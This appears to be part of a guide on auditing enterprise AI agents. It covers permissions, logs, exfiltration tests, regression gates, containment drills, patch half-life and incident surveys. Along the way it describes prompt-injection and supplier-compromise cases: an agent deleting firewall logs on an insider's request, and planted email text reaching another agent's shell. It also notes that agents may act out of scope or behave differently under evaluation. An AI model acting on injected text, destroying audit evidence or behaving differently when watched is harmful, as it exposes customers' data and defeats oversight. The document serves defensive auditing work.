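Companies often overestimate how well they can see their AI agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility into their agents, but 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, so at least half must have given both answers. Discovering an unknown agent can also mean that the company's search works, so the 82% doesn't measure how many agents are still hidden.

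### Permissions granted and permissions used

The security vendors Oso and Cyera have measured unused access from records. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. Workers used only 4% of them over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data. These figures show what an agent would inherit if it ran under an employee's account, not what agents typically hold.

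Suppose the support assistant's database account can read 25 tables and has read 6 of them in the past 90 days. Access to the other 19 is a good candidate for removal, but the assistant may on rare occasions need one of them, such as a list of product recalls. The company can remove access in stages and watch for failed tasks.

The fact that a permission was used doesn't prove that the assistant needs it, either. If planted text made the assistant open a table of bank details, the log would record that permission as used. Counting whole tables also hides excess access within them. The assistant reads the orders table every day, but each ticket concerns only one of 40,000 customers. The auditor should therefore check how many customers' records the assistant opened per ticket and how many it could have opened.

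Company leaders seem more confident in their AI agents' permissions than their practices justify. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for the vendor Cequence Security. Of these leaders, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up agents with least privilege.

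### Whether the logs can support an audit

Comparing permissions with use is only as reliable as the access log. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Even a complete log may not identify who acted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* reports that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. If the support assistant logs in as the employee who opened the ticket, the database records that employee's name for both the assistant's lookups and the employee's own. A separate account for each agent removes the ambiguity, provided the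 log also records which employee started the task.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of an agent destroying evidence. A company gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. They also warn that tools may act outside the agent's own monitoring, so the auditor also needs records from the mail server, database and network.

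### The running system and the approved design

The approved design for the redesigned assistant specifies four tools, a read-only database account, a fixed email recipient and no outside images. The auditor exports the live settings and compares them, along with the fingerprints of any supplier's code and tool descriptions, with what was approved. This comparison would reveal a restored shell.

A system may not enforce its settings, even when they match the design. In another example from the agencies, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a supplier's scheduling component with broad access, which the system checks only at startup. An attacker takes over the component and uses the stored approval to reach functions that should need a fresh check each time, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

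An auditor can test whether a system rechecks permissions by withdrawing one mid-session and attempting another call that needs it. If the call still succeeds, the system is relying on an earlier authorization decision. Mascellino reports that only 34.2% of the surveyed companies checked whether an agent had authority at the moment it acted.

Many companies may lack a design precise enough for such a comparison. In the survey that Zorz describes, about a quarter of respondents named defining exactly what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, blames the fear of disrupting a useful workflow. He says companies postpone the limits until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Without a written design, an auditor can list what the agent can do but can't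 tell which permissions are mistakes.

### Trying the closed exits

The auditor creates a fake customer record with a unique name and tries to get it out of the system. For the redesigned assistant, the attempts should include a reply with an externally hosted image, an email to a different recipient and a database query for another customer's number.

The auditor should send these calls directly to the tools as well as asking the model to make them. If the model declines to write the email, the mail tool never receives the call, so the test doesn't check whether the recipient limit works.

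The best evidence comes from the destination server. If the auditor's server receives a request for the image, the exit is open, whatever the assistant's log contains. If no request arrives, the exit may be closed or the server may be broken. To rule out a broken server, the auditor can first load the same image from an unrestricted computer and confirm that the server records the request.

Each check covers only one route. The employee's browser may block the image while a phone app or a log viewer loads it, so the auditor has to repeat the check wherever someone can open a reply.

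### Replayed attacks and the regression gate

Dehghantanha recommends running security tests automatically whenever the model, prompts or policies change. The suggested regression gate blocks a release if the unsafe action rate, the share of scenarios with a policy-breaking action, rises by more than 2 percentage points on any attack vector.

The words "on any attack vector" matter because an average can hide an increase on one vector. Suppose an update lowers the rate for emails from 6% to 2% but raises it for uploaded files from 2% to 6%. With equal numbers of tests, the average stays at 4%, but the gate blocks the release because the rate for uploaded files rose.

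Random variation makes a gate this narrow hard to use with small tests. Suppose the true rate is 5% on each of eight vectors and never changes. With 100 trials per vector for each version, the new version will appear more than 2 points worse on any given vector about 21% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.79^8 ≈ 85%

The same test would miss a real rise from 5% to 8% on one vector about 44% of the time. With about 640 trials per vector for each version, the false alarm rate per vector would fall to 5%. A company that can't run that many trials could run more trials only on any vector that fails the gate before blocking the release.

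Small increases can also accumulate. If the rate rises by 1.5 points in each of six releases, every release passes, but the total rise is 9 points. The company should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release. It also needs a stricter rule for attacks that code should make impossible. A 2-point margin would allow the success rate for stealing other customers' records to rise from 0% to 2%, even though a single success would show that the limit on database queries doesn't work.

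Dehghantanha advises recording the agent's version, the list of tools, and fingerprints of the prompts and policies so that the results can be compared later. The test cases should also look like ordinary tickets, since the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

### Time-to-contain

Time-to-contain measures how long an incident lasts:

time-to-contain = time of containment − time the incident started

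Containment can come from an automatic shutdown or from a person. Dehghantanha suggests measuring it in drills that introduce a safe but detectable problem, such as a prompt that makes the agent repeat an action endlessly. The company should report the median and slowest containment times.

Suppose five drills with the support assistant take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 190 minutes, with the slowest on a Sunday. The median is 3 minutes. If the assistant can send 10 emails a minute, it can send 30 during an attack of median length, but 1,900 during one as long as the Sunday drill. Limiting it to 2 emails a minute would cut the larger total to 380, even if nobody responded faster.

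The clock has to start with the first harmful action. If nobody noticed the Sunday drill for 180 minutes and it ended 10 minutes after the alarm, a company that started the clock at the alarm would report only those 10 minutes. Closing the assistant's chat window may leave its credentials valid and its unsent emails in a queue, so the drill should end only when the tools reject further calls and the queue has stopped.

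In Mascellino's report, 32.2% of respondents said their automated controls would catch and stop an agent acting out of scope within minutes. Another 54.5% relied on manual work that took hours. These times are company leaders' estimates, not results from timed drills. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, which would make it hard to determine when an incident began.

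Even a few hours between audits can be too long. Many agent frameworks use the LiteLLM package to connect to language models. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a version with a backdoor was available for three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times.

### Patch half-life

Patch half-life measures how quickly a company repairs a known flaw across all its systems. If N(t) is the number of deployments still vulnerable at time t, and t₀ is the time of disclosure, the half-life is the smallest Δt for which

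N(t₀ + Δt) = ½ N(t₀)

Suppose 40 agents use a vulnerable connector. After two days, 20 are still vulnerable, and after a month, 6 are. The half-life is two days, but an attacker can still exploit the last 6 agents. Besides the half-life, the company should report how long it takes to repair the last agent and which agents are still vulnerable.

Abandoned projects are likely to be among the last to lose their access. Mascellino reports that companies had paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these still had credentials and access to production systems. If an abandoned agent is missing from the inventory, it is also missing from N(t), and the half-life appears shorter than it is.

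Measuring exposure from the date of public disclosure can also understate it. Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak before the flaw became public, so a measurement starting at disclosure would include no vulnerable deployments, even though customers had been exposed for months. For vendor-hosted software, the company should ask the vendor when it received the private report and when it finished the repair.

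### What official and industry guidance asks for

The joint guidance covers nearly every step of the audit. Besides the register, it recommends regular audits of privilege changes, tests of incident response procedures and attack tests on agents. It sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum containment time, but some recommendations still have a clear pass or fail result. For example, an auditor can present an unregistered key and check whether the system refuses it.

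The agencies also say that many methods for testing agents' security are still evolving. Test results can change with minor differences in wording and only partly represent real use, which the agencies say makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, an assistant that can read 40,000 customers' records would be hard to justify, while one limited to the open ticket would be easier to justify.

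NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), uses the US government's new name for AI and includes plans for separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of October 20, 2026, the only overlay outline available for download was for predictive AI, so auditors didn't yet have an agent overlay to test against.

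OWASP published a list of ten risk categories for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of them to real incidents. The categories are:

- an attacker changes the agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privilege
- compromised suppliers
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
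- failures that spread from one system to another
- exploitation of people's trust in the agent
- agents that act against their owners' intentions

An auditor can use the list to find gaps in a set of replayed attacks. A test suite for the support assistant that contains only hidden instructions in emails would miss most of the list. The announcement gives no acceptable failure rate for any category. In June 2026, OWASP added a maturity framework, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes as a practical decision tool for matching governance to the agents a company deploys.

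The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has the most developed audit scheme of these organisations. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives and a 320-question questionnaire. A company can publish a self-assessment (Level 1) or have an outside auditor certify it (Level 2). *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gives auditors steps for each role, including model supplier, application developer and customer.

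The matrix includes controls for prompt injection and for testing the response to AI incidents. Bregkou notes that the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, had no equivalent of either. An AIUC-1 certificate from that period may therefore not cover containment drills. Bregkou's overview of the matrix also doesn't state a maximum containment time or attack success rate, so a buyer should ask for the drill results along with the certificate.

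*Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase as They Build AI Autonomy Foundations* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey for the vendor Strata Identity, found that 84% of respondents doubted their companies could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access.

### Surveys of incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives incident figures from the survey that also asked about unknown agents. The table compares this survey with the other two whose sample sizes appear above.

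| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year |
| Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 | 65% had agents act outside their intended scope |
| Zorz | Unclear | 1,100 | About 75% had an AI security issue or warning sign in the past year |

The figures are similar but measure different events. An agent that opens the wrong file without consequences has acted outside its scope, but many companies wouldn't call that an incident. In the Cequence survey, 29% reported a measurable impact. In the Token Security survey, 61% of the companies with incidents reported exposed data, or about 40% of all respondents.

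Results also vary between surveys on the same question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey for the vendor Zenity in which 47% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The figure was 65% in the survey for Token Security, released five days later. Differences in the respondents or the wording could explain the gap.

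All the named sponsors sell security products, and respondents reported on their own companies. The surveys are good evidence that agents often exceed their permissions. They don't show how often an attacker was responsible, or whether companies with a smaller attack surface had fewer incidents.

A company's own figures from before and after a change would be more useful. Microsoft's Windows scores and the NetWeaver measurements compare successive versions of software, but that software has no language model. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code's sandbox covers a system that has one, but it measures the drop in interruptions to users rather than in what an attacker can reach. A company could make a stronger case by publishing its source-action pairs, reachable records, attack success rates and containment times before and after the change, along with the share of ordinary tasks each version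 completed.

### When audit evidence expires

An inventory can go out of date within weeks. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, cites research by the vendor BeyondTrust that found a 466.7% increase in active enterprise agents within a year. If a company's agents grew steadily at this rate and it retired none, an inventory that was complete at the start would cover about 65% of them after three months.

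Other evidence expires when something specific changes.

| Change | What the company must check again | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or connector | Inventory, pair count, permissions and attack tests | Results for systems that don't connect to it |
| A new model | Attack success rates and ordinary task completion | Permissions and exits that the auditor tested without the model |
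| A supplier's update | Tool descriptions, code, exits and attack tests | Limits that the company's own code enforces |
| Cheaper or more skilled attackers | Attack success rates and ratings of how hard an attack is | The pair count and the list of permissions |

Attackers' costs can fall even if the company changes nothing. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran with safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra access because of a setup error. An analyst who rated an escape from the support assistant's environment as unlikely because it would take an expert weeks should reconsider that rating.

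A company can attach an expiry condition to each result. The result of the closed-exit check might expire after 30 days or after any change to the reply screen, whichever comes first. A fixed annual audit would miss a connector that someone adds in February and removes in November.

### Reductions that only move the attack surface

Removing the support assistant's shell can leave the company as a whole in the same danger. Suppose the operations team runs another agent that has a shell and accepts messages from the assistant. Text planted in a customer's email could lead the assistant to send a message that causes the operations agent to run a command. An audit of the assistant alone would count 3 pairs, one for each untrusted source that can reach email. The full count is 6, because the same three sources can also reach the shell through the operations agent. The auditor has to follow the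 data across team boundaries before counting.

A vendor can take over a function that the company has removed from its own system. If the company removes web access from the assistant but sends research questions to a hosted agent, web pages still influence the answers, and private data in a question still leaves the company. As in the ShadowLeak attack, the company's network records don't cover requests that start on the vendor's machines. Zorz quotes Nandakumara as saying that regulators and courts hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Before claiming a reduction, the company should ask the vendor for logs, limits on outgoing requests and the right to test them.

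Employees can also move the work to a tool that nobody logs. Suppose the original assistant corrected 300 addresses a week, and the company then made its database account read-only. Those corrections still have to be made. If employees now type them in by hand, the reduction holds, because no LLM is changing the records. If they paste customers' emails into a personal chatbot that controls their browser, the untrusted text still reaches the database, with the employee's full rights and without the audit trail.

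The auditor can trace the 300 corrections to the accounts and devices that made them. If one employee's account made a series of changes unusually fast, the auditor would have reason to look for an unapproved agent. The company could then offer a narrow correction form that requires the employee's approval. This would add a consequential action to the assistant, but it could remove the reason for using the unlogged tool.
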